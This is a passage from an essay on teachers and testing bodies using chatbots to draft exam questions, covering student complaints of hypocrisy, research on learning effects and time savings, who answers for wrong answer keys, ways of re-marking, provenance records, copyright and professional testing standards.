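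The two lecturers can truthfully publish this notice only if they have done the checking it describes, so having to write it gives them a reason to check. The same applies to large exams whose questions must stay secret. An honest notice for California's bar exam would have had to say that ChatGPT drafted questions and that most of the exam had not been trialled, but it could have done so without revealing any questions. Somebody at the State Bar or the court would probably have objected before the exam took place.

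## Is it right for a teacher to hand this work to a machine?

Some students would object to a machine-written exam even if the teacher fully disclosed it. They argue that since they have to do their own work, their teachers should too. Teachers have a good answer if they use a model only for drafting and still decide what to ask, check the answers and look at what the class got wrong, but not if they hand out a chatbot's questions unread.

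### Why students call it hypocrisy

In February 2025, Ella Stapleton, a final-year student at Northeastern University in Boston, found an instruction to ChatGPT in the middle of her business professor's lecture notes. His slides had distorted text and photos of office workers with extra body parts. Hill (2025) quotes her reaction in the New York Times report *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it*: "He's telling us not to use it, and then he's using it himself." Stapleton asked the university to refund the cost of the course, more than $8,000, and it refused. The professor, Rick Arrowood, told Hill he wished he had looked at the materials more closely.

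The syllabus banned only unauthorised use of AI, and a professor can authorise his own use, which is probably part of what students resent. Some professors who spoke to the newspaper had also used ChatGPT to write quizzes on required reading, and students complained that the results didn't always make sense.

School students have made the same complaint. For *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*, Gould (2026) spoke to Sika Agbkou, a 16-year-old in New York whose computer science teacher uses AI to write "exit tickets", short questions answered at the end of a lesson. Students may not use AI in that class, and Agbkou feels that teachers are not held "to the same standards".

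The argument has four premises:

1. The teacher forbids students to use a chatbot to answer questions.
2. The teacher uses a chatbot to write the questions.
3. Breaking a rule that you enforce on others is hypocritical, unless a relevant difference justifies it.
4. There is no relevant difference between writing a test with a chatbot and answering one with it.

If all four are true, the teacher is a hypocrite. The usual reply is that there is a relevant difference, because students write to learn and teachers write to measure. A student who has a chatbot answer the osmosis question learns little, and the mark no longer shows what the student knows. A teacher who has a chatbot draft the question can still use it to find out who understands osmosis.

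This works only if learning and measurement are the reasons for the ban, and teachers often give others.

| Reason for banning students' use of AI | Does it apply to a teacher who writes a quiz with AI? |
|---|---|
| Students learn by doing the work themselves | Mostly not, because the quiz exists for the students' learning |
| A mark should show what the student can do | No, because nobody is marking the teacher |
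| Chatbots make mistakes | Yes, so the teacher has to check the questions |
| Presenting a machine's work as your own is dishonest | Yes, so the teacher should tell students |
| AI harms the environment and takes work from artists | Yes, and neither checking nor telling students helps |

A teacher who tells students that chatbots are unreliable and then hands out an unchecked AI-written quiz is a hypocrite, and so is one who punishes undisclosed AI use while hiding their own. Juno Hayes, a 17-year-old whom Gould interviewed, objects to AI itself. Hayes worries about its effects on art, labour, thinking and the environment, and wants schools to stop using it altogether. That objection would apply even if students could use AI too.

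The reply also assumes that the teacher is measuring something. A teacher who sets a chatbot's quiz without reading it has skipped the thinking that makes a quiz a measurement, just as a student who submits a chatbot's essay unread has skipped the thinking the assignment was for. That teacher can hardly use the quiz's purpose as an excuse.

Students and teachers also face different consequences. A student who breaks the rule can fail, and Yelani Joseph, another of Gould's interviewees, says that teachers rely on detection software that is often wrong. When a teacher accused Agbkou of using AI on an essay, her father had to show the teacher the history of her Google document. Teachers rarely have to prove how they wrote a quiz, but they could save their prompts and edits and show them if asked.

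Ross (2026), in *Is It Hypocrisy When Teachers Use AI but Students Can't?*, argues that different rules for teachers and students can serve real learning goals, but that schools should not assume that adults use AI responsibly and students use it to cheat. A teacher who bans AI should give the reason when announcing the ban. "You need the practice, and I need to see what you can do" is a reason that students can check against the teacher's behaviour.

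Teachers can easily check their use of AI against the golden rule, which a panellist named Lee recommends in Education Week's *AI Assessments & Feedback Can Help Student Testing*. Under this rule, people should use AI on others only as they would want others to use it on them. Most teachers would probably accept a machine-written question on their own licensing exam if experts had checked it, but would be angry to fail because of one nobody had read.

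### Do the new school bans cover teachers?

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026, but neither stopped teachers from writing tests with it.

New York City's one-year AI ban covers software that students themselves use, from preschool to 8th grade (about age 13 or 14). It affects nearly 600,000 students, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). High schools may use AI only for limited purposes, such as lessons about AI, career courses and supervised pilots. Teachers may still use approved tools for planning.

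New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* bars staff from using AI for grading or for decisions about students, including promotion and graduation, and says teachers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they produce. The note does not mention test writing, which seems to count as planning. But a machine-written final exam can affect whether a student moves up a grade, so the line between planning and deciding is less clear than the policy suggests.

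The Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI on the laptops and tablets it gives to students. According to Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, the block affects about 378,000 students, but the district cannot stop them from using AI on their own devices. Administrators imposed the block without a school board vote. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that teachers may still use AI on district devices.

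New York's different rules for teachers and students mostly fit the reasons it gives. The chancellor's note says that generative AI can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning and make it easier for students to skip the thinking they need to do. These concerns are about children's learning. The note also warns of inaccurate and biased output, which matters just as much when a teacher uses the tool. New York makes teachers responsible for accuracy, but that addresses the problem only if they check the output.

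### What students think is fair

In the only survey that directly compares students' and lecturers' use of AI, few students would choose an arrangement like this. *To Use or Not to Use* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) analysed answers from 156 university students, mostly in North America, Europe and Australia, about using AI in their own assignments and about lecturers using it to grade them.

| | Students should use AI in assignments | Students should not |
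|---|---|---|
| Lecturers should grade with AI | 48 (31%) | 10 (6%) |
| Lecturers should not | 40 (26%) | 58 (37%) |

About two-thirds of the students wanted the same rule for themselves and their lecturers, though they disagreed about what it should be. A quarter would allow AI for themselves but not for their lecturers. Many schools do the reverse, and both positions are open to the charge of inconsistency. Only ten students would allow it for lecturers alone.

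The survey is a weak guide to opinions about quizzes because it asked about grading. Grading judges one person's work, so students may well be more relaxed about a lecturer who drafts questions with AI. The sample was also small, and the students answered an open online form. Of the 123 students who gave usable comments, 22 percent questioned the reliability of AI's answers, and 37 percent worried that relying on AI would make lecturers think less and teach worse. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 79 percent because it counts only the 34 students who raised concerns about quality.

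Students may also overestimate how much of their teaching is machine-written. Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, asked 236 teachers and students at German universities how often they used AI for six academic tasks, and paid them extra for correctly guessing the other group's answers. Students used AI more than teachers did, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Each group overestimated the other's use, and students assumed that teachers used AI about as much as students did.

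The six tasks didn't include writing tests, so students might guess more accurately about quizzes. But Albers and colleagues point out that students who overestimate how much their teachers use AI may feel more justified in using it for their own assignments. The suspicion of hypocrisy could do harm even in a class whose teacher wrote every question without AI.

### Are students owed a teacher's attention?

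A teacher who lets students use AI too avoids the charge of hypocrisy but still faces another complaint. Hill reports that students who pay high fees expect a person to teach them, and that they could ask a chatbot themselves for free. This complaint is fair when the teacher adds nothing, but weaker when the teacher chooses the topics, throws out bad questions and goes through the results with the class, because a student alone with a chatbot gets none of that.

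Students also have a stronger claim to a teacher's attention when they receive feedback on their own work than when they take a quiz written for the whole class. One student in Hill's report, Marie, found her professor's exchange with ChatGPT pasted beneath her essay, including a request for "really nice feedback", and concluded that the professor had not read the essay. Paul Shovlin, an English professor at Ohio University, sympathised with Marie but saw nothing wrong with professors generating slides if they edit them with their own expertise. He compared this to using materials from publishers.

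The best evidence of what students might lose is a randomised trial that Sungu, Lira and Duckworth ran in 14 middle and high schools in Turkey in spring 2025 and reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. They gave some teachers an assistant based on GPT-4o and left the others to teach as usual. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students. Over ten weeks, the teachers with the assistant used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

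Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, which would put an average student at about the 46th percentile of the other group instead of the 50th. Average exam results did not change. But among students of teachers whose classes had done worse before the trial, exam results were 0.13 standard deviations lower and confidence 0.18 lower.

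These effects are modest, and the trial cannot show that machine-written questions caused them, because teachers used the assistant for many kinds of material. Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, and that teachers without the assistant were free to use other AI tools. The trial also lasted only one semester, and many students scored near the top of the exams, which makes differences harder to detect.

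Still, the way teachers used the assistant fits the students' complaint. According to Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, half of the conversations had at most two prompts from the teacher, so teachers mostly took what the model gave them. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treated the output as a first draft, while weaker ones were more likely to use it unchanged. If so, the teachers who could gain most from help with writing questions also most need to be careful with it.

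### Will teachers lose the skill?

Kirschner argues that preparing materials is a central part of teaching because it is how teachers come to understand the content and their students. To write the wrong options for the osmosis question, for example, a teacher has to consider which mistakes this class is likely to make. Three of the ten students chose B, "It shrinks, because water moves out". A teacher who wrote that option to catch students who have the direction of flow backwards knows what to explain in the next lesson, while one who took it from a chatbot may record three wrong answers without addressing the misunderstanding.

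A teacher who drafts a quiz with a chatbot can still learn what students misunderstand by reading the results, but is more likely to miss it. One precaution is for the teacher to choose mistakes from last week's homework and have the chatbot write questions around them, so that the teacher still does the part that depends on knowing the class.

Many teachers may not have much question-writing skill to lose. According to an article in the education magazine Kappan, researchers have found for 30 years that teachers are weak at designing good classroom tests, and many have had no training in it. These teachers could even learn from a chatbot that drafts several versions of a question and gives a reason for each distractor.

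But the same weakness makes it harder to check a model's drafts. A teacher who doesn't know what makes a distractor work will not notice that three of them are absurd. Nobody seems to have tested whether teachers who use chatbots get worse at writing questions, and the Turkish trial is at most indirect evidence. Writing a few questions by hand for each test would take little time, keep the skill in use, and give the teacher something to compare the machine's questions with.

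### What teachers and students gain

Teachers want the time these tools can save. The clearest measurement of that saving comes from a randomised trial of 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools. The trial's report, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, from the English education research organisation NFER, found that teachers who used ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week preparing lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds, while those who used no generative AI spent 81.5 minutes. The saving of about 25 minutes a week, or 31 percent, comes to about 16 hours over a 38-week school year.

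Writing questions and quizzes was among the main uses, but the time saved was measured across all lesson preparation, so the share that came from quizzes is unknown. The teachers used ChatGPT 3.5, the free model in summer 2024, and newer models may save more. A panel of experts who didn't know how the teachers had made their materials found no difference in quality between the two groups. This does not contradict the Turkish result, because the panel judged materials rather than learning, and materials that look equally good can still interest students less.

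Saving time is a good reply to the complaint about attention only if the teacher spends some of that time on students. A teacher who spends the 25 minutes with the three students who misunderstood osmosis gives them more attention than one who spends it typing wrong answer choices.

A model can also fit a test to a course. In the field study of 91 American college classes by Isley and colleagues, a program used course materials to write a separate exam for each of the 71 classes outside statistics. Few colleges could pay experts to do this. Students benefit because they are tested on what their own lecturer taught, though the quality of model-written questions still varies.

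The third gain is practice, because answering questions from memory helps people learn. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with about 60 students in two data science courses. For one week, students answered machine-written questions every 10 to 15 minutes during two two-hour lectures. That is 16 to 24 rounds of questions per course, far more than most lecturers would write by hand. Students averaged 89 percent on a quiz the following week, compared with 73 percent after a later week of lectures without practice.

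The 16-point gap is large, but practice was not the only difference between the two quizzes. They covered different material at different times, so the second may have been harder. An and colleagues did not randomly assign students to practise or not. They compared practice with no practice, so the result cannot show that a machine's questions teach as well as a lecturer's. That comparison is still the right one for a lecturer who would otherwise set no practice. The instructor was expected to check the questions before students saw them, so the result provides little evidence about unchecked ones.

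Companies that sell practice questions make stronger claims. Van Campenhout and Clark (2026), in *Student Attitudes and Perceptions of AI and AI-Generated Practice in the Classroom*, surveyed 234 students who had used such questions in three courses at Iowa State University. In each course, between 69 and 82 percent found the questions very or moderately helpful, and most had not known that AI wrote them. Both researchers work for VitalSource, which makes the questions, and most of the evidence they cite that the questions improve learning comes from the company.

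They also cite research from Carnegie Mellon University in which practice was about six times as effective as reading alone. That research was about the university's online courses, not VitalSource's questions. The company's studies of its questions go back to 2021, before ChatGPT, so the questions may not come from a large language model. Independent researchers should repeat the learning studies before a school relies on them to buy the product.

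### What the test would have been otherwise

Most teachers don't have a whole evening to write a quiz, though critics often compare a chatbot's quiz with one that a skilled teacher has written that way. Teachers are more likely to reuse last year's quiz, copy from a publisher's bank or search old exams. In Tes' *How I use AI to build better assessments* (2026), the maths teacher Shabih Bashir values past papers but uses AI to help because finding the right ones takes a lot of time. Universities run short of questions too. Ahmed and colleagues used GPT-4 partly because medical schools' question banks were running out, a problem that open-book exams during the Covid pandemic had made worse.

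A reused quiz may be circulating among students, and a publisher's question may test something the class never covered. A chatbot quiz that the teacher has checked will often be better than either. But old questions have the advantage that students have already answered them, so a teacher who remembers that last year's question 7 confused everyone can drop it. The best use of a model may therefore be to fill gaps in a set of questions that have already worked, and to replace those that students have seen too often.

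The case for using a machine is weak, however, if the teacher would otherwise write a careful test and enjoy doing it. The teacher would save time but lose questions that probably separate strong students from weak ones at least as well as the machine's.

### People who write questions for a living

A teacher who drafts a Friday quiz with a chatbot takes little work from anyone else. Testing companies are different, because they pay specialists to write questions. In the Hong Kong study by Law and colleagues, producing 100 finished questions took about 22 hours when GPT-4o wrote the drafts and about 91 hours when it didn't. These figures are only a rough guide to how much paid work is at stake, because the study's writers were emergency doctors, not full-time question writers.

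A company that wanted the same number of questions would need only about a quarter as much expert time, nearly all of it for review. It would have to produce about four times as many questions to keep its experts equally busy. Some companies do want many more, since large question banks keep questions secret for longer, but there are no good figures on how many writers have lost work. A company that saves this much owes its writers at least early warning and a chance to train as reviewers. Under the golden rule, it should also pay properly for review, since careful checking is skilled work.

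Companies also have a selfish reason to keep some writers. Models often work from human examples, as they did in the Polish trial and in Isley's study. New human-written questions also let a company check the quality of its machine's questions. About a fifth of ETS's test content still starts without a machine draft. If people write that fifth, and ETS tries both kinds of question on the same test takers, it can find out when the machine's questions are worse than the human ones.

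## Who answers for a faulty question?

Some faulty questions will reach students however carefully people check them. Whoever marked a faulty question should answer to the students first, even if a machine wrote it, because that person can explain the mark and change it. Its author, the question bank that passed it on and the company that sold the software should then help to correct it wherever else it is used.

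### One wrong answer key in two schools

Suppose once more that the model marked B ("It shrinks, because water moves out") as the answer to the osmosis question, when the right answer is A. Ms Varga, who wrote the prompt, skims the draft and uses it in a practice quiz. Six of her ten students choose A, and the software marks them wrong. Nobody complains, because the quiz is ungraded. Ms Varga then uploads it to a question bank that teachers at several schools share. A year later Mr Bello, who teaches at another school, imports the question into a graded test, and his best students choose A and lose a mark.

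| Who | What they could have done beforehand | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Measure how often the model writes wrong keys and publish the rate | Improve later versions |
| Software vendor | Have a program solve each question again before a teacher sees it | Alert teachers to similar errors |
| Ms Varga | Answer the question without looking at the key | Correct the bank's copy and tell her own class |
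| Her school | Give her time to check | Find out whether other quizzes went out unread |
| Owner of the bank | Require the name of someone who checked the question | Write to everyone who downloaded it |
| Mr Bello | Answer the question himself, and look at the results before recording marks | Re-mark the test |
| His school | Make a rule for checking imported questions | Hear appeals and change recorded grades |

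Ms Varga's weaker students did better on the question than her stronger ones, which was a warning that it might be faulty. But she uploaded the question without the results, so Mr Bello could not see this.

Even if she had checked the question well, he would still need to check his own copy, because copying can introduce new faults. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) examines a large collection of multiple-choice questions that researchers use to test AI models. Some of the questions list pieces of one option as separate options, because the option was split when the question was copied from its source. Others have no right answer, perhaps because someone cut five options to four and removed the correct one. Software can also spoil a sound question. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" when the key is "4".

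Publishing a list of a question bank's errors does not correct them. Two and a half years after that examination of MMLU, two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder found 63 wrong answer keys among 69 disputed MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Few question banks get as much scrutiny as MMLU, so errors in a bank for schools could easily last longer.

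The owner of a question bank can look for errors without waiting for complaints. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions. It chose its own answer before judging the official one, and a second reviewer then had to defend the official key against each objection. Of 136 objections, 125 survived. The researchers had picked most of the questions because AI models disagreed on them or got them wrong, so the result doesn't show how common wrong keys are. The audit also relied on models throughout, but it would give the owner a short list of questions for a person to check. The collection also contained ten pairs of questions with identical wording before the options, and someone who corrects one copy can easily miss the other.

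Duolingo is in a better position than most question banks to find faulty questions, because it owns the questions and runs the test. Von Davier and colleagues describe how the company monitors its questions, scores and individual test sessions. A bank that just hands out copies of its questions gets students' answers only if teachers send them back.

### Why "the AI wrote it" is no excuse

Answering for a question means explaining it to the people it affected and putting it right. Legal liability means the law can make someone pay compensation or face a penalty. Ms Varga, who shared her quiz for free, probably owes nobody money, but she owes the bank's users a correction. Mr Bello's students should not have to prove negligence to get a mark back.

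Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, combine two views of accountability. In the first, people are to blame when their faulty action caused harm, and accountable when they step forward to answer for it. In the second, from the political scientist Mark Bovens, a person has an enforceable duty to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question it, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. On this view, someone can be accountable without being the most to blame, for example because of their position or because they are best able to explain.

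That fits Mr Bello. Ms Varga was arguably more careless, but Mr Bello's students have never heard of her. He chose the question and gave marks for it, and he can change those marks this afternoon. If he sends his students to Ms Varga, and she sends them to the software vendor, they may never get an answer. Cooper and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it becomes hard to say who is responsible.

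Telling students that "the AI wrote it" is useful because it identifies where the error began, but it leaves out a person's decision to put the question on a test that counts. The model's mistake could not harm anyone's grade until that decision was made. The model also cannot re-mark a paper or face a penalty. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) points out that nobody can fully explain why a model produced a particular question. Blaming the model therefore leaves students without an explanation. Cooper and colleagues use the term scapegoating for the habit of treating computers as moral actors so that people can shift blame to them.

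The excuse would be better if the teacher had good reason to trust the question. Suppose the vendor had advertised that an expert checked every key, and no expert had. Mr Bello would still owe his students a correction, but the vendor would deserve most of the blame. In practice, vendors tend to display banners telling staff to check everything. The warning is honest, but it moves the blame to the teacher. Cooper and colleagues describe software companies that keep ownership of a product while using their terms of service to deny responsibility for it. They also criticise the attitude that bugs are inevitable. Some wrong keys are bound to occur in a large set, but a vendor can still make checking easier by hiding the key until the teacher has answered the question.

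### Teachers who have a tool but no time

A teacher who chose to use a chatbot to save time can't reasonably complain about having to check its work, but a teacher does have grounds for complaint if the school requires the tool, expects more quizzes because of it, and allows no time to read them.

Reviewers in a trial of computer science questions took about 64 seconds per question, according to *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments*. At that speed, checking a 40-question test takes about 43 minutes, more than the 25 minutes a week that ChatGPT saved teachers in NFER's trial. The emergency doctors in Hong Kong took about eleven times as long per question.

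Experts also make mistakes when they have too little time. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each of the exam's questions and did not have to check each one's accuracy fully. The research organisation FutureHouse later judged about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading. The exam's makers also favoured questions that AI models got wrong, which probably contributed to the errors.

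In the account of blame that Cooper and colleagues use, people are to blame only if they acted faultily, and it is hard to find much fault in someone who had no real alternative. So a teacher who warned the school that the quizzes were going out unread has a fair defence if the school blames them. The teacher still has to correct the marks, because the students had even less choice. The school should answer for the conditions it created, and an administrator who requires the tool should be willing to explain the error to parents.

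A school that asks for three quizzes a week instead of one because the tool is fast also gives teachers two more quizzes to check. It should either pay for the extra checking time or accept fewer quizzes, and let teachers reuse old questions instead of the tool's. If the number of quizzes has not changed, the school can fairly reply that teachers have always set quizzes in a hurry and that nobody ordered them to skip the check.

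### Correcting the marks

Students can help to find errors, but only if they can see the answer key and someone replies to them. India's National Testing Agency (NTA), which runs many of the country's entrance and eligibility exams, publishes a provisional key and invites challenges. A successful challenge changes the key for every candidate. Each challenge costs 200 rupees, which the agency refunds if the challenge succeeds, according to The New Indian Express' *NTA says answer key challenge designed to be fair to all students* (2026).

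Applying the correction to everyone is the best part of this system, since many students who lost the mark will never notice the error. The fee is harder to defend because, although it discourages frivolous challenges as the agency intends, it also falls on candidates who have a real doubt and little money, even though a successful challenge benefits everyone. Nor has it kept the number of challenges small. The Pioneer's *NTA urges UGC-NET candidates to formally challenge alleged errors* (2026) quotes sources who said that one medical entrance exam drew 10,000 challenges and that the agency withdrew one question. Many of those challenges may have been mistaken or about the same question, so the figures don't show whether the agency was too strict.

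An appeal also needs a reply that gives reasons. After a history exam that the agency held between December 2025 and January 2026, candidates objected to nine questions and two translations. They say they had received no clarification by the time the final results came out. LawChakra, an Indian legal news site, reports that the Delhi High Court ordered the agency to set up an expert committee. A teacher can usually avoid such a dispute by explaining in two sentences why the answer key is right.

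A teacher who accepts that a key is wrong can correct the marks in several ways, which affect students differently. Five students from Mr Bello's class took a test of 20 questions with a pass mark of 60 percent. The right answer to the osmosis question is A, but the key is B.

| Student | Answer chosen | Right on the other 19 | Wrong key stays | Key corrected | Question dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
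| Amina | A | 11 | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Ben | B | 11 | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| Carla | A | 17 | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Dev | C | 18 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Ella | A | 19 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Amina passes only if Mr Bello corrects the key. Carla and Dev get the same score with the corrected key, but dropping the question puts Dev about five points ahead, even though Dev answered it incorrectly.

Even when a teacher means it as a kindness to everyone, dropping a faulty question instead of correcting the key lowers the score of every student who answered it correctly, except those with perfect scores. It raises the score of nearly everyone who got it wrong. Among students who answered correctly, weaker ones lose more, so Amina loses 2.1 points and Carla loses 0.5. Among those who got it wrong, stronger ones gain more, so Dev gains 4.7 points and Ben gains 2.9.

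Correcting the answer key is better than dropping the question when one option is clearly right. If two options are defensible, the teacher should accept both. Dropping it makes sense when no option is right, or when the question lacks information that students needed. None of these remedies compensates a good student for time spent looking for an answer that wasn't there.

Ben's case is harder if Mr Bello has already told him that he passed. Many teachers would raise the marks that were too low and leave the others alone, so that no student loses marks because of the teacher's mistake. That is reasonable in an ordinary class, where Ben's pass doesn't harm Amina. But if the two were competing for one scholarship, keeping Ben's mark would leave them tied when Amina should be ahead, so Mr Bello would have to lower it and apologise.

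Dropping a few questions from a long test rarely changes the overall ranking. When *From Small to Large* removed 125 disputed questions from its comparison of twelve AI models, every model's score rose by two or three points, and the ranking changed only in that two tied models were no longer tied. Dropping questions matters most for students who are tied or close to the pass mark, so their tests deserve a second look.

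Sometimes there are too many faults for rescoring. In August 2026 the NTA decided to repeat the English, commerce and sociology papers of UGC-NET, the exam that determines who can become an assistant professor, hold a research fellowship or enter a PhD programme. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that a committee had found factual, translation and wording errors, as well as questions repeated from earlier exams. Candidates did not have to pay again, but they had to prepare again and resit the exam in September. The decision affected more than 20,000 people, according to Hindustan Times' *UGC-NET to reconduct three exams due to errors* (2026). Repeating an exam is also hard on candidates who did well the first time, so it should be the last resort.

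### What to state when publishing a question

Ms Varga wrote her question for practice, but she could not control what Mr Bello did with it. The same is true of anyone who posts questions to a bank, sells them on a marketplace for teachers or includes them in an open textbook, which others may copy and adapt. Once people have copied a question, correcting the original does not correct their copies. A publisher therefore has to give later users enough information to decide whether the question suits their purpose. Ms Varga could have attached a note like this:

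> Gemini 3 drafted this question in March 2026, and I rewrote option D. I answered it once without seeing the key. Ten first-year biology students tried it, and six chose the right answer, A. Nobody has checked whether it is harder for some groups than others. It is suitable for practice, but a second person should check it before it is used in a graded test. It has never been corrected. Corrections can be sent to Ms Varga at the address below.

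If the note names the model, people who discover that the model often makes a certain mistake can find the questions it drafted. The check and the trial help Mr Bello decide how much more checking to do, and the level helps him avoid giving a first-year question to a final-year class. The contact is the most important part, because without it he can correct his own copy but not anyone else's. Writing the note might also have made Ms Varga notice that her students' most common answer was not the one in the key.

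Some teachers who share questions as a favour may stop if they have to do paperwork, so a question bank should accept questions marked "Nobody has checked this". People who sell questions have a heavier duty, because buyers pay partly to avoid writing and checking questions themselves, and a seller can now produce thousands in a day. A seller who has not read the questions should not sell them as ready for use, and should notify buyers and refund them if an answer key turns out to be wrong.

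### Records that follow a question

A note for users has to be short, so an institution also needs a fuller account of how it made each question, which testing specialists call a provenance record. Without one that outsiders can inspect, a dispute can arise like the one over India's UGC-NET papers. Business Today reported experts' claims that the National Testing Agency had relied heavily on AI in preparing the papers, and Madhyamam (2026) reported the agency's denial. Business Today notes that the use of AI would not prove that it caused the errors.

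The errors alone don't show whether a chatbot wrote the questions. The sociology paper misspelled the scholars Ritzer and Parsons as "Putzer" and "Parsow". These look more like misread handwriting or a bad scan than the work of a chatbot, which rarely misspells famous names. In the English paper, candidates counted about 67 of 150 questions that had appeared in an earlier exam, and a person copying from old papers could easily have caused that. A record of who or what drafted, translated and approved each question would have resolved most of this in a day. According to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), the agency has since introduced a four-stage check for questions and translations.

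*Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Antoun Yaacoub, Zainab Assaghir and Anuradha Kar, 2026) proposes attaching such a record to every question and certifying it. The record covers how the question originated (model, prompt and date), what kind of thinking it requires, what reviewers did, and any warnings about bias or ethics. A program uses some of this information to label the question green, yellow or red.

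The model writes a question, labels the level of thinking it demands (from remembering a fact to creating something new), and gives a reason for the label. A separate program then predicts the level from the question's wording and gives a confidence estimate. The researchers tried this on 500 computer science questions.

| Label | Main conditions | Questions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
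| Green | Confidence of at least 0.90, a complete explanation, no bias warning | 198 (39.6%) | Certified without human review |
| Yellow | Confidence from 0.60 to 0.89, or a minor problem | 215 (43.0%) | Instructors reviewed 100: approved 38, edited 41, rejected 21 |
| Red | Confidence below 0.60, or a serious problem | 87 (17.4%) | Rejected |

Reviewers took about 44 seconds per question with the record and 64 without it. In one case, the program's highlighting led a reviewer to notice that a distractor was also correct. These are good reasons to keep records, but the green label is much less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends mainly on whether the program can identify the kind of thinking a question requires. The osmosis question clearly asks students to apply an idea, so it could get a green label even with B as the key.

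The researchers don't report a human review of the 198 green questions. If 3 percent of their keys were wrong, a school would have certificates for about six questions with wrong keys. Under the proposal, the institution is ultimately responsible for accuracy, and it is hard to see how a school can meet that responsibility for questions nobody has read. A person should answer every green question before it counts towards a grade. At 64 seconds each, answering all 198 would take about three and a half hours.

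*The Computational Assessment Stack* suggests a more useful label: a provenance record that lists a question's author, version, supporting evidence and one of three states. Either an expert vouches for the question, students' answers confirm it, or students' answers cast doubt on it. After Ms Varga's quiz, the osmosis question would have moved to the third state, and a question bank could have withheld it from graded tests until someone reviewed it. This works only if teachers send results back to the bank, which few will do unless the software makes it easy.

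### Copyright and confidential material

A marketplace seller may not own a machine-written question. The US Copyright Office holds that typing a prompt does not by itself make someone an author, though copyright can cover what a person adds, such as substantial edits or an original selection of questions. Ms Varga's rewritten option is probably too short to qualify, but her selection and arrangement of questions for a whole quiz might. Since 1988, British law has given the copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who arranged for its creation, although the government has considered dropping that rule.

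Weak ownership matters most to testing companies, which may find it harder to act against someone who republishes their questions. It mostly helps teachers, because others can correct and reuse a question without asking permission. A seller who claims full copyright in unedited drafts may be charging for rights that don't exist.

A machine-written question can also copy one that somebody else owns. Models learn from text that may include old exams, and they sometimes reproduce passages closely. The risk is probably higher when a prompt names a particular exam or includes real questions as examples. A teacher can search the web for a distinctive sentence from the draft, but that won't find a question behind a paywall or in a secret bank. It is safer to ask the model for a new situation and then change it further by hand.

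If a teacher pastes next month's secure exam into a chatbot and asks for similar practice questions, the chatbot's company now has the text, and the class may practise on close copies of questions that are supposed to be new. Many companies may also use consumer chatbot conversations to train later models unless the user opts out. Only the owner of a secure test can decide to share it, under an agreement about how the company stores and uses it.

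The same care applies to students' work. A teacher who wants distractors based on last week's mistakes can type "Some students think that water leaves the cell" instead of uploading anyone's homework. Removing names does not always make the work anonymous, since an essay about a student's family can identify its author.

Provenance records also contain personal information, because they include reviewers' decisions. Yaacoub and colleagues suggest using pseudonyms for reviewers and keeping the records at the institution. This protects a junior teacher from public blame for one missed error, but the school has to keep a list of who is behind each pseudonym so that a student with a complaint has someone to ask.

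## What do laws and professional standards require?

Machine-written test questions rarely break a law. The testing profession's rules cover them, although those rules predate ChatGPT by eight years. The European Union's AI Act puts strict duties on software that admits, evaluates or monitors students, but does not list writing test questions among these uses. Schools and universities usually hold teachers responsible for whatever a chatbot gives them, but have few ways to find out whether anyone checked it.

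### The testing profession's rulebook

The American associations for education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME) jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. According to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, each association's governing body has approved the book as best practice for its members. The current edition appeared in 2014.

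Its first chapter, *Validity*, explains that a test can go wrong by measuring less than it should or by also measuring something unrelated to the subject. ChatGPT's culturally responsive biology questions measured too little, because they left little room for genetics and cells. The question about a restaurant tip measured something unrelated to the subject. The chapter also says that a test used to decide on promotion or graduation should cover only what students had a chance to learn. A model that writes questions from a module's title has no information about what those students were taught.

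Later chapters contain numbered standards. Five of them matter most here.

| Standard | What test developers should do | What this means for machine-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Measure the intended skill, and limit the effect of language, culture and other irrelevant factors | Take out the restaurant tip |
| 4.7 | Document how they wrote, reviewed, tried out and selected questions | Keep the prompt, the draft and the edits |
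| 4.8 | Have experts review the questions, analyse data on them, or both, and record the experts' qualifications and training | Use reviewers who know the subject, and record who they were |
| 6.13 | Send corrected scores to everyone who might act on wrong ones | Tell the admissions office, as well as the student, about a wrong key |
| 12.4 | Show how well the test covers the subject, and what it leaves out | Count the topics in the whole set |

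These standards apply no matter who or what wrote the first draft, so a company cannot avoid them by using a model. It also cannot easily meet standard 4.8 by having a second model review the first one's work, because a model has no professional qualifications to record and so hardly counts as an expert. The company would have to rely on students' answers instead, which may not reveal an outdated fact.

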